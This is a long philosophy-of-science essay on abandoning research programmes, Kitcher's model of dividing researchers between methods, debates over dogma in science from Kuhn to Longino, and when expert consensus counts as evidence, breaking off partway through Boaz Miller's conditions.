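Whether it is reasonable to give up a research programme may depend on what else scientists use it for. By 1908 astronomers had no better explanation of Mercury's orbit than the planet Vulcan, but they could reasonably stop looking for Vulcan and list the orbit as unexplained. Giving up Newton's laws would have been a far greater loss, because they had no other way to calculate the motions of the planets. If scientists use a programme for only one problem, they lose little by abandoning it and leaving that problem unsolved.

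### Feyerabend's dilemma

Lakatos never said how long a "sustained effort" should last, and Feyerabend argued in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970) that this omission created a dilemma. Lakatos had criticised Popper for condemning theories too quickly, since a theory that has failed a test may recover. Feyerabend replied that a degenerating programme may recover too.

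Suppose the rules required scientists to abandon any programme that had gone thirty years without a confirmed new prediction. Scientists would then abandon some programmes that were about to recover, which is the fault Lakatos found in Popper's rules. Feyerabend asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" A limit on the number of failed predictions would raise the same problem. Without a limit, scientists never know when to apply the rules and can stay with any programme for ever. Feyerabend thought Lakatos had chosen this option and kept his standards only as a "verbal ornament".

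The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares rules of this kind to a state whose police may call people criminals but may never arrest anyone, which is hard to tell from anarchy. Feyerabend welcomed that conclusion and dedicated his 1975 book *Against Method* to Lakatos as a "fellow-anarchist".

Lakatos replied in "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions" that Feyerabend and Kuhn had confused appraising a programme with advising scientists what to do. He held that scientists may stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it "and even after". Taking this risk is rational as long as they do not deceive themselves about it, so they must keep a public record of how each side is doing.

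Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme, but wrote that they could mostly do so only in private. In his view, journal editors should refuse their papers, which would usually just restate their position or explain away contrary evidence by adjusting the wording, and research foundations should refuse them money.

This weakens his reply. An editor or foundation that acts on Lakatos's appraisals is treating them as advice, and scientists without money can hardly produce the confirmed predictions that would revive their programme. His definition of rejection causes the same difficulty, because a reason to stop working on a programme is a reason to act. His policy is easier to defend for editors than for funders. An editor can judge a finished paper, turning down one that only patches old failures while publishing another from the same programme that makes a new prediction.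 A foundation has to decide before the work is done, and may have little to go on except the programme's record.

Lakatos accepted that decisions to give up a programme would be controversial. He compared his rules to a judge's directions to a jury, because they tell scientists what they have to agree on, namely whether a programme is progressing. He also wanted scientists to be able to appeal against the verdict.

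Lakatos never published a fuller answer. Feyerabend sent him drafts of the argument during the last six years of Lakatos's life. According to the encyclopedia, Lakatos's surviving letters contain no counterargument, only joking threats to take Feyerabend apart. Others have answered for him, but they disagree. *Musgrave's "Appraisals and Advice"* names John Worrall among those who agreed with Lakatos that a methodology should not advise scientists. Musgrave offered a deductive argument that it should. Musgrave (1976), in *Method or Madness?*, tried to rescue research programmes from "epistemological anarchism", as his subtitle puts it. The encyclopedia article, which Musgrave co-wrote, still describes the dilemma as an open problem.

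A methodology could recommend that most of a field move to the progressive programme while a few people continue with the degenerating one. This would guide the field's decisions without telling each scientist to stay or leave, and it would avoid ending a programme that might recover.

### Accepting a theory and working on it

Advice of this kind assumes that people can sensibly work on a theory they do not believe. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that scientists often do. He distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it "as if it were true", from pursuing it, which means working on it, for example by developing or testing it. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer 2026) explains why philosophers needed this distinction. A new theory has usually been tested less than an established one, so if scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new theory could ever gather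 enough support to replace it. Philosophers call this the problem of innovation.

Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's proposal that bacteria cause peptic ulcers was worth pursuing before it was worth accepting, because most research at the time still pointed to acid. A theory can also be worth accepting but not pursuing, so scientists can have a good reason to stop working on one that has succeeded. David Hilbert's work on invariants, a branch of algebra, solved a long-standing problem and left little for others to do. The discovery of DNA's structure, by contrast, opened a new field because it suggested how genes are copied.

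Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it resolves part of Feyerabend's dilemma. Repeated failure may be reason enough to stop accepting a programme without settling whether anyone should work on it. But a foundation with a limited budget still has to choose which programmes to fund, so philosophers have looked for signs that a theory is worth pursuing.

Laudan proposed using a theory's rate of progress to decide whether to pursue it. He held that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most significant problems overall, but that it is always rational to pursue one that is solving new problems faster than its rivals. For example, early in the nineteenth century John Dalton's atomic theory had serious difficulties, and the dominant theory of chemical affinities had a century of successes behind it. But Dalton's theory implied that elements combine in fixed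 proportions, which gave chemists a productive way to work out relative atomic weights.

Fischer raises several objections to this criterion. A new theory has no record, so its rate of progress cannot explain why the first people worked on it. A theory may solve few problems only because few people are working on it. Past progress may not continue, and the verdict depends on the period over which progress is measured. Since discovering the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists have searched for other new particles without a conclusive result. Particle physics has therefore made little progress of this kind since 2012, although it was a great success over the twentieth century as a whole. Its recent record is also a poor guide to what a more powerful collider might find.

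Laurie Anne Whitt proposed in 1992 that scientists should also consider the guidance a theory gives for future research. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the Solar System, with electrons in place of planets, so physicists could ask what in the atom corresponded to each known feature of the Solar System. Such an analogy is useful until physicists have explored the whole comparison, and then they have one less reason to continue with the theory. Whitt's criterion resembles Lakatos's positive heuristic, and it can apply to a theory that has had no successes yet.

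Fischer adds that a theory is more worth pursuing if scientists have a feasible way to test it. With present technology, physicists would need a collider about 10¹⁰ metres across, roughly a tenth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, to reach the energies at which gravity matters in particle collisions. They may accept that the problem is important and still have good reason not to spend money on that experiment.

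Jamie Shaw doubts that anyone can rank basic research projects. He cites studies in which reviewers' scores for papers and proposals had some value in predicting later success, such as citations, for up to about five years but not beyond. Shaw concludes that where no practical need sets a deadline, funders might as well treat all proposals as equally promising. Fischer replies that basic research has deadlines too. If physicists build no successor to the Large Hadron Collider, young researchers will have no machine to train on, and the field may be unable to resume later. The evidence about reviewers still gives funders good reason to distrust confident long-range forecasts, including forecasts that a programme is finished.

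### Ten researchers and two methods

Even a reliable ranking of theories would not determine how many people should work on each. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined that an experiment by the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier shifted the evidence slightly, from 51:49 in favour of the phlogiston theory to 49:51 against it. If every chemist followed the evidence, they would all change sides at once. Each would be acting reasonably, but the whole field would be working on a theory with barely better than even odds of being right.

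Kitcher did not think that Laudan's distinction solves this problem by itself. Someone who works alone and wants true beliefs should normally pursue the theory most likely to be true, since work on a false theory will probably produce more mistakes. A member of a group can reasonably work on the less probable theory because colleagues are already working on the more probable one.

Suppose ten researchers want to find the structure of a molecule, and they have two methods, A and B, of which only one can succeed. If *n* people use A and *m* use B, the chances of success are:

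- method A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)
- method B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.7ᵐ)

The 0.6 and 0.3 are the chances of success that the two methods would approach with unlimited staff. Each researcher added to a method closes 30 per cent of the gap between its current chance and that limit, so the first few help most. Because the methods cannot both succeed, the chance that the group finds the structure is the sum of their current chances.

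| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance A succeeds | Chance B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The group does best with six people on A and four on B, although everyone agrees that A is the better method. The tenth person on A would raise the total by only 0.007, whereas the first person on B raises it by 0.09. Kitcher gives a general formula for the best number of people on A:

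*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Here *N* is the number of researchers, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two ceilings, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. In the example, *k* is −ln 0.7, or about 0.357, and the formula gives 5.97.

Researchers who each chose the method more likely to succeed would not arrive at this division. Someone working alone has a 0.18 chance of success with A and a 0.09 chance with B, so all ten would choose A. Kitcher suggested that ambition could help. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. With all ten on A, each has a 0.058 chance of the prize, and anyone who moved to B alone would have a 0.09 chance. People therefore move, without anyone planning it, until eight are on A and two are on B, when nobody can gain by switching. The group's chance of success is then 0.72.

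Ambition works less well when a method needs several people before it has any real chance of success. Nobody then gains by switching alone, so a large group may all stay with method A. Kitcher noted that a laboratory head who can move a whole team at once may overcome this problem.

Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg have criticised Kitcher's model and a later one by Strevens. As Weisberg explains in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, slightly weakening two key assumptions makes the models behave quite differently. Kitcher acknowledged that the researchers in his model know the chances of success much more exactly than real ones do. In the example, if everyone wrongly believes that B's ceiling is 0.1, a person who moves to B expects only a 0.03 chance of the prize, so all ten stay on A and the group's chance of success is 0.58. A funder with the same belief who wanted only to maximise the group's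 chance would still put two people on B, which would raise the true chance to 0.72.

A field should therefore not rely on competition for credit to keep its less popular approaches alive. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (2015) likewise argues that institutions, not only an invisible hand, can play a major part in dividing research well. It also points out that scientists cannot easily switch methods, so a field needs to plan ahead when training and recruiting people.

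### Funding the rivals of an accepted theory

Kitcher's reasoning offers a reply to Feyerabend's question about waiting a little longer. Waiting has a cost, which is whatever the same people could have achieved elsewhere. Suppose that B keeps failing and that each failure lowers the ceiling researchers assign to it, while A's ceiling stays at 0.6. The best number of people on B then falls gradually:

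| B's ceiling | Best number on B, out of ten | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.58 |

No deadline is needed, and no single failure ends the programme. If B later makes a successful prediction, its ceiling rises and it should get more people. The last researcher should leave when B's ceiling falls below about 0.024, a twenty-fifth of A's. Nobody can measure a ceiling, so funders would have to estimate it from a programme's record and from signs of promise like those Whitt described. They may well disagree about what the next researcher could add, but that question is easier to answer than whether the programme is dead.

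The table also leaves out what it takes to restart an abandoned programme. Once everyone stops working on B, nobody can produce the prediction that would revive it, and its methods may be lost. This is a reason to keep one or two people on a programme that has fallen slightly below the line if their work is cheap, but a weaker reason if they need an expensive machine.

The case for a large second team weakens as the evidence for the accepted theory grows. For a choice between two theories, Kitcher compares putting everyone on the more probable one with giving both enough people for a fair trial. On his simplifying assumptions, dividing the field is better if:

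*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities of the two theories, and *p* is the chance that the true one will overcome its problems if enough people work on it. The value of having had everyone on the true theory is *u*₁, and the smaller value of settling the question with a divided field is *u*₂. Suppose that *u*₁ is 1, *u*₂ is 0.8 and *p* is 0.5. Dividing the field is then worth 0.4. If the theories have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, putting everyone on the more probable one is worth only 0.2, so the field should divide. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, it is worth 0.9, so everyone should work on the more probable theory. The comparison assumes that a rival needs a substantial team, so it leaves open whether to give a small grant to one or two people.

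Kitcher's example of a worthwhile minority is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could be strong enough to move the continents, and most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing it, and geologists eventually accepted that continents move. Kitcher thought geology benefited from these few supporters, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

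A field can keep its consensus and still fund rival programmes if it decides separately which theory to rely on and which research to fund. Textbook authors, doctors and engineers should rely on the theory that the evidence supports best. Funders should ask what one more researcher would add to each programme, and review the answer every few years, because reviewers' forecasts are unreliable beyond that. They can also ask supporters of a rival theory to state in advance which new result they expect, so that reviewers can check it next time. Supporters cannot then cite their grant as evidence that the theory is probably true, because a funder may have good reasons to back a theory with a one-in-twenty chance of being true.

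## Is it dogmatic to keep a theory whose predictions have failed?

A field can fund rival programmes and still rely on a theory that has failed some of its tests. Critics sometimes call this dogma, meaning that no criticism or evidence could change the experts' minds. A failed prediction does not show that the charge is fair, since astronomers had good reasons to keep Newton's theory when Mercury strayed from its calculated path. Thomas Kuhn, who did much to explain why scientists keep such theories, used the word "dogma" himself and thought research depends on dogma.

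### Kuhn on what commitment does

Kuhn tried out the idea in 1959 at a conference in Utah on identifying scientific talent. According to Nye (2016), in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves*, the usual view at the time was that creative scientists clear their minds of accepted opinion. Kuhn replied that even the greatest scientists design almost none of their research to be revolutionary, and that they enter their field through a "dogmatic initiation" into an established tradition.

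Thomas Kuhn discussed the role of dogma in science at a symposium in Oxford in 1961 and published his paper in 1963 as "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research". By dogma he meant a deep commitment to a shared way of doing research, which scientists acquire as students and seldom question. He accepted that this commitment makes them resist new ideas, but argued that it is also useful to research.

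A shared theory lets scientists stop arguing about fundamentals. In the early eighteenth century, some students of electricity took attraction to be the basic effect and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic, and a third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid. Each group had trouble with effects that another group took as its starting point. In the 1740s Benjamin Franklin proposed a theory that accounted for nearly all of these effects, and researchers could then agree on what to investigate in detail. Franklin's theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, as Kuhn pointed out in a passage that Margaret Masterman quotes in Lakatos and Musgrave, but scientists accepted it knowing of this fault.

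Commitment also keeps scientists working on problems that seem to refute their theory. The Moon's orbit slowly turns, and in 1747 Alexis Clairaut calculated that Newton's law of gravitation explained only about half of this turning. He proposed changing the law. Within two years he found that his approximation had been too rough, and that a fuller calculation using the original law gave roughly the observed figure. The philosopher Samuel Schindler's *Normal Science* explains Kuhn's attitude to such proposals by comparing research to a jigsaw puzzle, in which nobody may cut the pieces to make them fit.

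Kuhn argued that commitment to a theory helps scientists notice anomalies. For example, Le Verrier could tell that a small part of the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit was unexplained only because he had used Newton's laws to calculate how much of it the other planets cause. The more precisely scientists apply a theory, the smaller the discrepancies they can notice. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn wrote that normal science, or puzzle-solving within an accepted framework, does not aim at novelty, but he thought it was an especially effective way of bringing about a change of framework.

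The Mercury example supports a weaker conclusion than Kuhn's. Le Verrier had to use Newton's laws to find the anomaly, but he did not have to believe them. Lakatos pointed out in the radio talk published by the LSE that Newton himself never believed that bodies attract each other at a distance. Commitment may still matter in practice, because few people would do such laborious calculations with a theory they expected to be wrong.

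### The replies of Popper, Watkins and Lakatos

In a paper he read to his critics at a 1965 conference in London, printed in Lakatos and Musgrave, Kuhn wrote that "the abandonment of critical discourse" marks a field's transition to a science. By the Hellenistic period, astronomers had turned from debating fundamentals to solving puzzles, which philosophers have never done. Kuhn thought scientists resume that debate only in a crisis.

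Popper replied in "Normal Science and its Dangers", where he admitted that normal science exists and that he had been only dimly aware of the distinction before Kuhn drew it. But he thought the normal scientist was someone "one ought to be sorry for", because bad teachers had taught him a technique without encouraging him to ask the reasons for it. He recalled Philipp Frank complaining in about 1933 that most of his engineering students wanted only "the facts" and were uneasy about any theory that was not generally accepted. Popper feared that if this attitude became normal it would endanger science and even civilisation.

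Popper also disputed Kuhn's historical claim that each science has one dominant theory at a time. He pointed out that atomic theories of matter, theories of continuous matter and attempts to combine them had competed since antiquity, and that the debate had been fruitful. Later historians have found similar cases. Nye mentions the two accounts of the chemical bond that Linus Pauling and Robert Mulliken developed in the twentieth century, which had different premises and tools but turned out to be complementary. Historians of chemistry have also found that even Lavoisier's chemical revolution consisted of many gradual changes. If this history is right, scientists can do detailed research without agreeing on a single framework, and Kuhn exaggerated how much agreement they need.

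Popper thought scientists needed some dogmatism and should not give up a theory at its first failure, because people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how powerful their theories are. His colleague John Watkins added that a stubborn defence is healthy as long as other people are free to criticise and test the theory. The question then concerns the whole field rather than the individual scientist, because a field may need both stubborn defenders and persistent critics.

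Watkins's main charge was that Kuhn had made science resemble a religion. He imagined a theologian working on two Bible passages that seem to contradict each other. The theologian accepts as doctrine that the Bible contains no contradictions, so he looks for a reading that reconciles them. Kuhn's normal scientist is equally sure that every puzzle has a solution within the framework. Watkins also noted that Kuhn wrote of "initiation" and "conversion", and described scientific education as probably narrower and more rigid than any other, except perhaps that in orthodox theology.

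Kuhn had an answer to a related difficulty about astrology, which Watkins found baffling. Astrologers also made predictions that failed, and they always had an excuse. According to Kuhn, they were not doing science, because their failures gave them no puzzles to solve. An astronomer whose prediction failed could correct old observations or adjust part of the model, and see whether the next prediction was better. An astrologer could blame an unknown hour of birth, but that did not lead to a better horoscope. Kuhn's distinction is useful because it directs attention to what people do after a failure, but it doesn't completely answer Watkins, whose theologian does have puzzles.

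Watkins's other argument was that Kuhn's account could not explain where new theories come from. If normal scientists could not even consider an alternative, the inventor of a new framework would have to switch to it all at once, which Watkins thought incredible. Newton's inverse-square law had a long prehistory, which Duhem had traced back through Robert Hooke, Kepler and Copernicus, so people must have been thinking along unorthodox lines while the old framework still prevailed. Masterman, who worked in computing and defended Kuhn, called parts of Watkins's account a gross distortion, and thought it obvious to anyone doing research that normal science exists. Both could be right, since most scientists may be solving puzzles while a few consider alternatives.

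Like Popper, Lakatos opposed blind commitment to a theory. In the radio talk he called it "an intellectual crime" and said that scientists are sceptical even of their best theories. But he rejected Popper's test for it, which was to ask people what would make them give up their theory. A Marxist might have no answer, but Lakatos thought that some of Newton's followers would have had none either. He cared instead about whether supporters kept a public record of their programme's failures. On this view, people are blindly committed if they ignore or hide the record, but someone who knows it in detail can carry on without being blindly committed.

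### Was normal science ever dogmatic?

Schindler believes Popper and Watkins misread Kuhn, and that many later philosophers repeated the mistake. On his reading, normal scientists are justified in keeping their framework and pragmatic about its faults. A framework wins acceptance because it solves problems that its competitors cannot, as Franklin's theory of electricity did, and the solutions that follow are further evidence for it. Every theory conflicts with some observations, so anyone who gave up a theory whenever this happened would have none left. Researchers who examined every anomaly would get little else done. Kuhn compared changing theories to retooling a factory, which is worth the expense only when the old tools no longer do the job.

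Two of Schindler's examples are Copernicus's theory and the Higgs boson. If the Earth orbits the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones during the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and astronomers did not detect the shift until 1838, because the stars are so far away. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in the 1960s and found it in 2012, after searches in the 1980s and later had failed. In both cases scientists kept the theory and kept looking. Schindler asks why they would have made the effort if they had been dogmatic.

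That argument is too weak, because Watkins's theologian also works hard to resolve the contradictions. A dogmatist has a motive to look for evidence that would remove an objection. The search for the Higgs boson is not a good test either. The theory did not predict the particle's mass, so each unsuccessful search excluded some possible masses without contradicting the theory. Schindler has a better argument. Physicists kept Newton's theory for decades despite the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but they accepted Einstein's theory once it had proved more successful, which they would not have done if they had been unable to change their minds.

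Kuhn's 1963 paper is the hardest evidence for Schindler to explain, since its title contains "dogma", the word he wants to remove from Kuhn's account. He replies that Kuhn used the word to mean deep commitment and the expectation that puzzles have solutions, and never said that scientists must be uncritical. Kuhn wrote there that scientists gain a paradigm only "with difficulty", which suggests that they need evidence for it. Kuhn also seems to have regretted the word. He left it out of his account of normal science in *Structure*, did not allow anyone to reprint the paper, and agreed to take part in the 1965 conference only if the organisers removed "Dogma" from the title of his session.

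Kuhn's regret shows he thought the word misleading, but he did not withdraw everything he had used it to describe. The paper states that students are "neither invited nor equipped to evaluate" the tradition they learn. Schindler answers that this applies only to students, who can judge the framework for themselves once they know enough. But Kuhn's 1965 paper confines debate about fundamentals to times of crisis, which leaves mature scientists little occasion to judge the framework. Schindler acknowledges the phrase about abandoning critical discourse and attributes it to Kuhn's wish to sharpen the contrast with Popper.

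Schindler's case also has a gap between its two parts. He shows that a field can have good evidence for the theory it keeps. But Kuhn was describing the function of dogma, and a habit can be useful to a field even if its members did not acquire it because it was useful. A physicist who trusts Newton's laws only because a teacher did is still uncritical, even though the laws have excellent support and the consensus is warranted.

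Marletta (2013), in *Dogmatism, Learning and Scientific Pratices*, similarly distinguishes individual from group dogmatism. Ordinary dogmatism is an individual's overconfident assertion of a belief, whatever the evidence against it. Marletta's "social dogmatism" is a community's unquestioning adherence to the rules of its practice, which students learn by copying solved problems such as the pendulum and the inclined plane. Scientists need shared standards to tell a good objection from a bad one, just as players need agreed rules to dispute a move.

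Marletta goes too far, however, in treating a scientific framework as a set of rules that nobody can judge by how well it agrees with reality. Kuhn, whom Schindler quotes, insisted that nature cannot be forced into "an arbitrary set of conceptual boxes". Physicists discovered that Newton's law of gravitation is not exact, a kind of discovery that nobody could make about the rules of chess.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who also spoke at the 1965 conference, offered a simpler test. He thought that Kuhn's talk of dogma was a deliberate exaggeration, like saying that we are all mad really, and that it confused two kinds of authority. Physicists between 1700 and 1880 reasonably started from Newton's mechanics because of what the theory could do. But some eighteenth-century followers of Newton's *Opticks* held to the particle theory of light out of deference to Newton, even after others had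 proposed an alternative with as much experimental support. Toulmin would call only this deference dogma. The test is clear in principle but hard to apply, because people who defer to a great scientist usually have arguments as well.

### Polanyi's theory of adsorption

Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, had been in such a dispute himself. Kuhn cited his writings on the role of established beliefs and apprenticeship in science. During the First World War, Polanyi worked on adsorption, in which molecules of a gas collect on the surface of a solid such as charcoal. He supposed that the solid attracts gas molecules from some distance away and, near its surface, compresses them into a liquid layer that can be many molecules thick.

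If this is right, the attraction at any point depends only on where the point is, and not on the temperature. At the outer edge of the liquid layer its strength is:

*ε* = *RT* ln(*p*ₛ/*p*)

Here *R* is the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature, *p* the pressure of the gas, and *p*ₛ the pressure at which the gas would condense without the solid. A given volume of adsorbed liquid has the same *ε* at every temperature, so measurements at one temperature predict the results at another. If charcoal at 0 °C holds a certain volume when the gas is at a hundredth of its condensation pressure, then at 50 °C it will hold the same volume when the gas is at about a forty-ninth of its condensation pressure at that temperature. Polanyi found that existing measurements of carbon dioxide on charcoal agreed with the theory.

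Meanwhile, the American chemist Irving Langmuir was developing a different account, which Polanyi had not heard of. Langmuir held that the forces at a surface resemble chemical bonds and reach no further than one molecule. The gas therefore forms a single layer, and the fraction of the surface it covers is *Kp*/(1 + *Kp*), where *K* depends on the materials and the temperature. This soon became the standard view.

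In the early 1920s Polanyi presented his theory in Berlin to an audience that included Albert Einstein and Fritz Haber. They rejected it because it seemed to conflict with what physicists had learned about the structure of matter. Physicists thought the forces between atoms were electrical, in which case molecules near the surface should have screened those further out from the attraction. Einstein had recommended Polanyi's first paper for publication and exchanged long letters with him about thermodynamics, so he was not prejudiced against an unknown outsider.

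The objection disappeared in 1930, when the physicist Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain why even neutral molecules attract one another. These attractions add up, and molecules in between do not screen them. London and Polanyi published a joint paper that year applying the result to adsorption, but many chemists took much longer to accept Polanyi's theory. Chemists now use its descendants for gases held in the fine pores of materials such as activated carbon. Einstein and Haber were therefore wrong to dismiss it, although Langmuir's theory remains the basic account of gases that bond chemically to a surface in a single layer.

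Polanyi (1963), in *The Potential Theory of Adsorption*, defended the scientific system even though it had rejected him. He argued that scientists must have a shared view of the world, and must presume that evidence against it is mistaken even when they can't find the mistake. He thought scientific institutions could not maintain their discipline without the authority of this shared view. He called the dangers of that authority "an unceasing menace to scientific progress" but accepted the risk. He also thought that scientists could not avoid the difficulty by claiming only that their views are probable, because anyone who acts on a view is committed to something beyond the evidence.

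Polanyi's testimony carries some weight because he had suffered from the practice he defended. But he also had a philosophical stake in it, as he had been writing about the role of belief and authority in science since the 1940s. A single case also cannot show whether the policy is good. To judge that, we would need to know how many of the theories scientists dismiss this way are wrong, and how much the field loses by dismissing the others. People remember Polanyi's theory because it succeeded, and have forgotten most of the ones that failed.

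His defence is more convincing for the 1920s than for the years after London's work, because a presumption against unorthodox evidence is reasonable as long as there is some way to overturn it. In the 1920s, Einstein and Haber had a specific reason for their verdict, drawn from the best physics of the day, and Polanyi could see what he would have to overcome. When London removed that reason, chemists should have reconsidered. Those who went on ignoring the theory could no longer appeal to the old objection, and their neglect begins to look like dogma.

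### Longino's four conditions

The American philosopher Helen Longino has tried to say what a community needs if criticism is to be able to change its mind. She proposed four conditions in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and revised them in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002):

- **Recognised venues.** Scientists have public places, such as journals and conferences, in which to criticise evidence, methods and assumptions.
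- **Uptake.** The community does more than tolerate criticism. Its beliefs change over time in response to the discussion.
- **Shared standards.** Critics and defenders can appeal to publicly known standards, so that a criticism is relevant to what the community is trying to do.
- **Tempered equality of intellectual authority.** Nobody's view prevails through political or economic power. Differences in knowledge may still affect how much weight people give to an opinion, which is why the equality is "tempered".

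Longino's conditions apply to a community, so they allow individual members to be as stubborn as Popper and Watkins thought useful. They also don't depend on how many predictions have failed. Soviet biology under Lysenko did not meet the fourth condition, because his political backing decided whose views prevailed. Astronomers studying Mercury's orbit after 1859 seem to have met all four. They argued about the anomaly in print and by common standards, and some were willing to change the law of gravitation.

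Polanyi's case is mixed. He had a venue, and he and his critics shared standards of evidence. The standing of Einstein and Haber may have counted for more than their argument, though their knowledge of physics justified giving their views some extra weight. Chemists fell short on uptake, since many of them were slow to respond after London had answered the main objection.

Uptake is also the hardest of the conditions to apply. A community may leave its theory unchanged because it ignores its critics, or because it has examined their criticisms and found them mistaken. Telling these apart requires checking whether anyone answered the objections, and how well. That takes knowledge of the subject, so an outsider cannot easily use Longino's conditions as a checklist. She also expects critics to respond to replies, so those who repeat an objection without addressing the reply cannot complain of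 being ignored.

A community could discuss everything politely, satisfy Longino's conditions and still be wrong. Astronomers who satisfied them in 1900 believed a theory that was not exact. But the conditions do give a reason to expect that a mistake will come to light if somebody finds the evidence for it.

### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

Max Planck, a founder of quantum physics, remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, rather than because they are convinced. If this were generally true, it would be strong evidence of dogmatism. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a related idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by examining whether the death of a leading scientist changes who publishes in the field and what they publish.

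The economists began with nearly 13,000 eminent life scientists in the United States, chosen by criteria such as large grants, many citations and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Between 1975 and 2003, 452 of them died while still active in research. To identify the small fields each had worked in, the economists used a program that matches biomedical papers by subject. They then compared these fields, before and after the death, with similar fields whose leading scientist had not died. The timing of a premature death has little to do with the state of a field's theories, so the death probably caused any differences that appear afterwards.

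After the scientist's death, former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 per cent more. Their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited and drew on different earlier work. Many came from newcomers to the field rather than the scientist's established rivals.

Few of the eminent scientists were editing journals or sitting on grant committees when they died, so direct control of publication and money cannot explain much of the effect. The economists concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader in the field. Outsiders were also less likely to move in where the leader's collaborators formed a close group or held influential positions. This suggests a problem with Longino's fourth condition that rejected papers would not reveal, because the people who stay away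 never submit one.

The study gives Planck's remark only limited support. An increase of 8.6 per cent is noticeable, but most of the outsiders' papers would have appeared anyway, so eminent scientists do not shut everyone else out. The study also did not measure whether anyone accepted or rejected a theory. Scientists may avoid a field because its leader dismisses new ideas, or because they expect the leader to solve the best problems first, which involves no dogmatism. Some of the newcomers may have brought a new method without disputing the old theory, and a highly cited paper may be wrong.

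The study also pooled fields whose leading ideas were doing well with fields whose predictions had been failing. If dogmatism caused the effect, outsiders should have moved in most strongly where the dead scientist had been defending a failing theory. Testing this would require judging how well each field's theories had been doing before the scientist died.

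## When does agreement among scientists count as evidence?

Voters, judges and scientists in other fields rarely have the time or training to judge from the measurements and calculations whether a field is right to keep a theory. But they can often find out how many experts accept the theory, who those experts are and how they reached their view. Philosophers call this second-order evidence, as opposed to first-order evidence about the subject itself, such as observations of a planet.

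The number of experts who agree means little on its own. Suppose an expert accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. Learning that this expert accepts a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4. An equally good, independent second expert who accepts it multiplies the odds by 4 again. But if the second expert always repeats the first one's opinion, the two will agree whether the claim is true or false, so the second opinion doesn't change the odds. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made this point in 2001 about a guru's followers, whose agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion.

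Scientists rely on one another's results, so they are not independent witnesses, but they don't blindly follow a leader either. A large group that divides up the work can learn more than its members could alone. An outsider therefore needs some way to tell useful cooperation from copying.

### Knowledge as the best explanation

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), Boaz Miller treats agreement as a fact to be explained. Someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen and finds chewed cheese beside a small hole infers that there is a mouse, because a mouse is the best explanation. Similarly, an outsider may infer that a scientific claim is probably true if the best explanation of scientists' agreement on it is that they know it.

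Miller considers three other explanations for agreement. Experts may present a united front for reasons unrelated to the truth. In a 1956 report on radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences, leading geneticists hid their disagreements about safe doses. According to John Beatty, who studied the episode, they feared that physicists would take over the subject and thought the public could not cope with uncertainty. Experts may also be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped watch. Or something may have misled them, such as a shared prejudice or evidence that happens to point the wrong way.

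Aviezer Tucker argued in 2003 that bias is unlikely to explain agreement in a large, varied and uncoerced group, since different people have different biases. Miller replies that different biases can push people in the same direction. For example, for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most doctors and researchers believed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. Palmer, an eminent scientist, had published what looked like a refutation of the rival bacterial theory, whose supporters had much lower standing. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies had little reason to support a theory that would replace long-term medication with one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to make his case.

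Miller also calculates that if various influences make each of 100 people 95 per cent likely to accept a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is only 0.6 per cent, but the chance that at least 90 do is 99 per cent. Such influences could therefore easily produce a near-consensus on a false claim.

Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation:

- **Social calibration.** The experts mean the same things by their terms and share basic assumptions and standards of evidence. A document that governments agreed at a United Nations population conference in Cairo in 1994 seems to fail this condition. One study found that the parties could sign it because phrases such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" were open to different interpretations.
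- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Several different kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. The consensus on ulcers did badly here, since most researchers set aside the case for bacteria.
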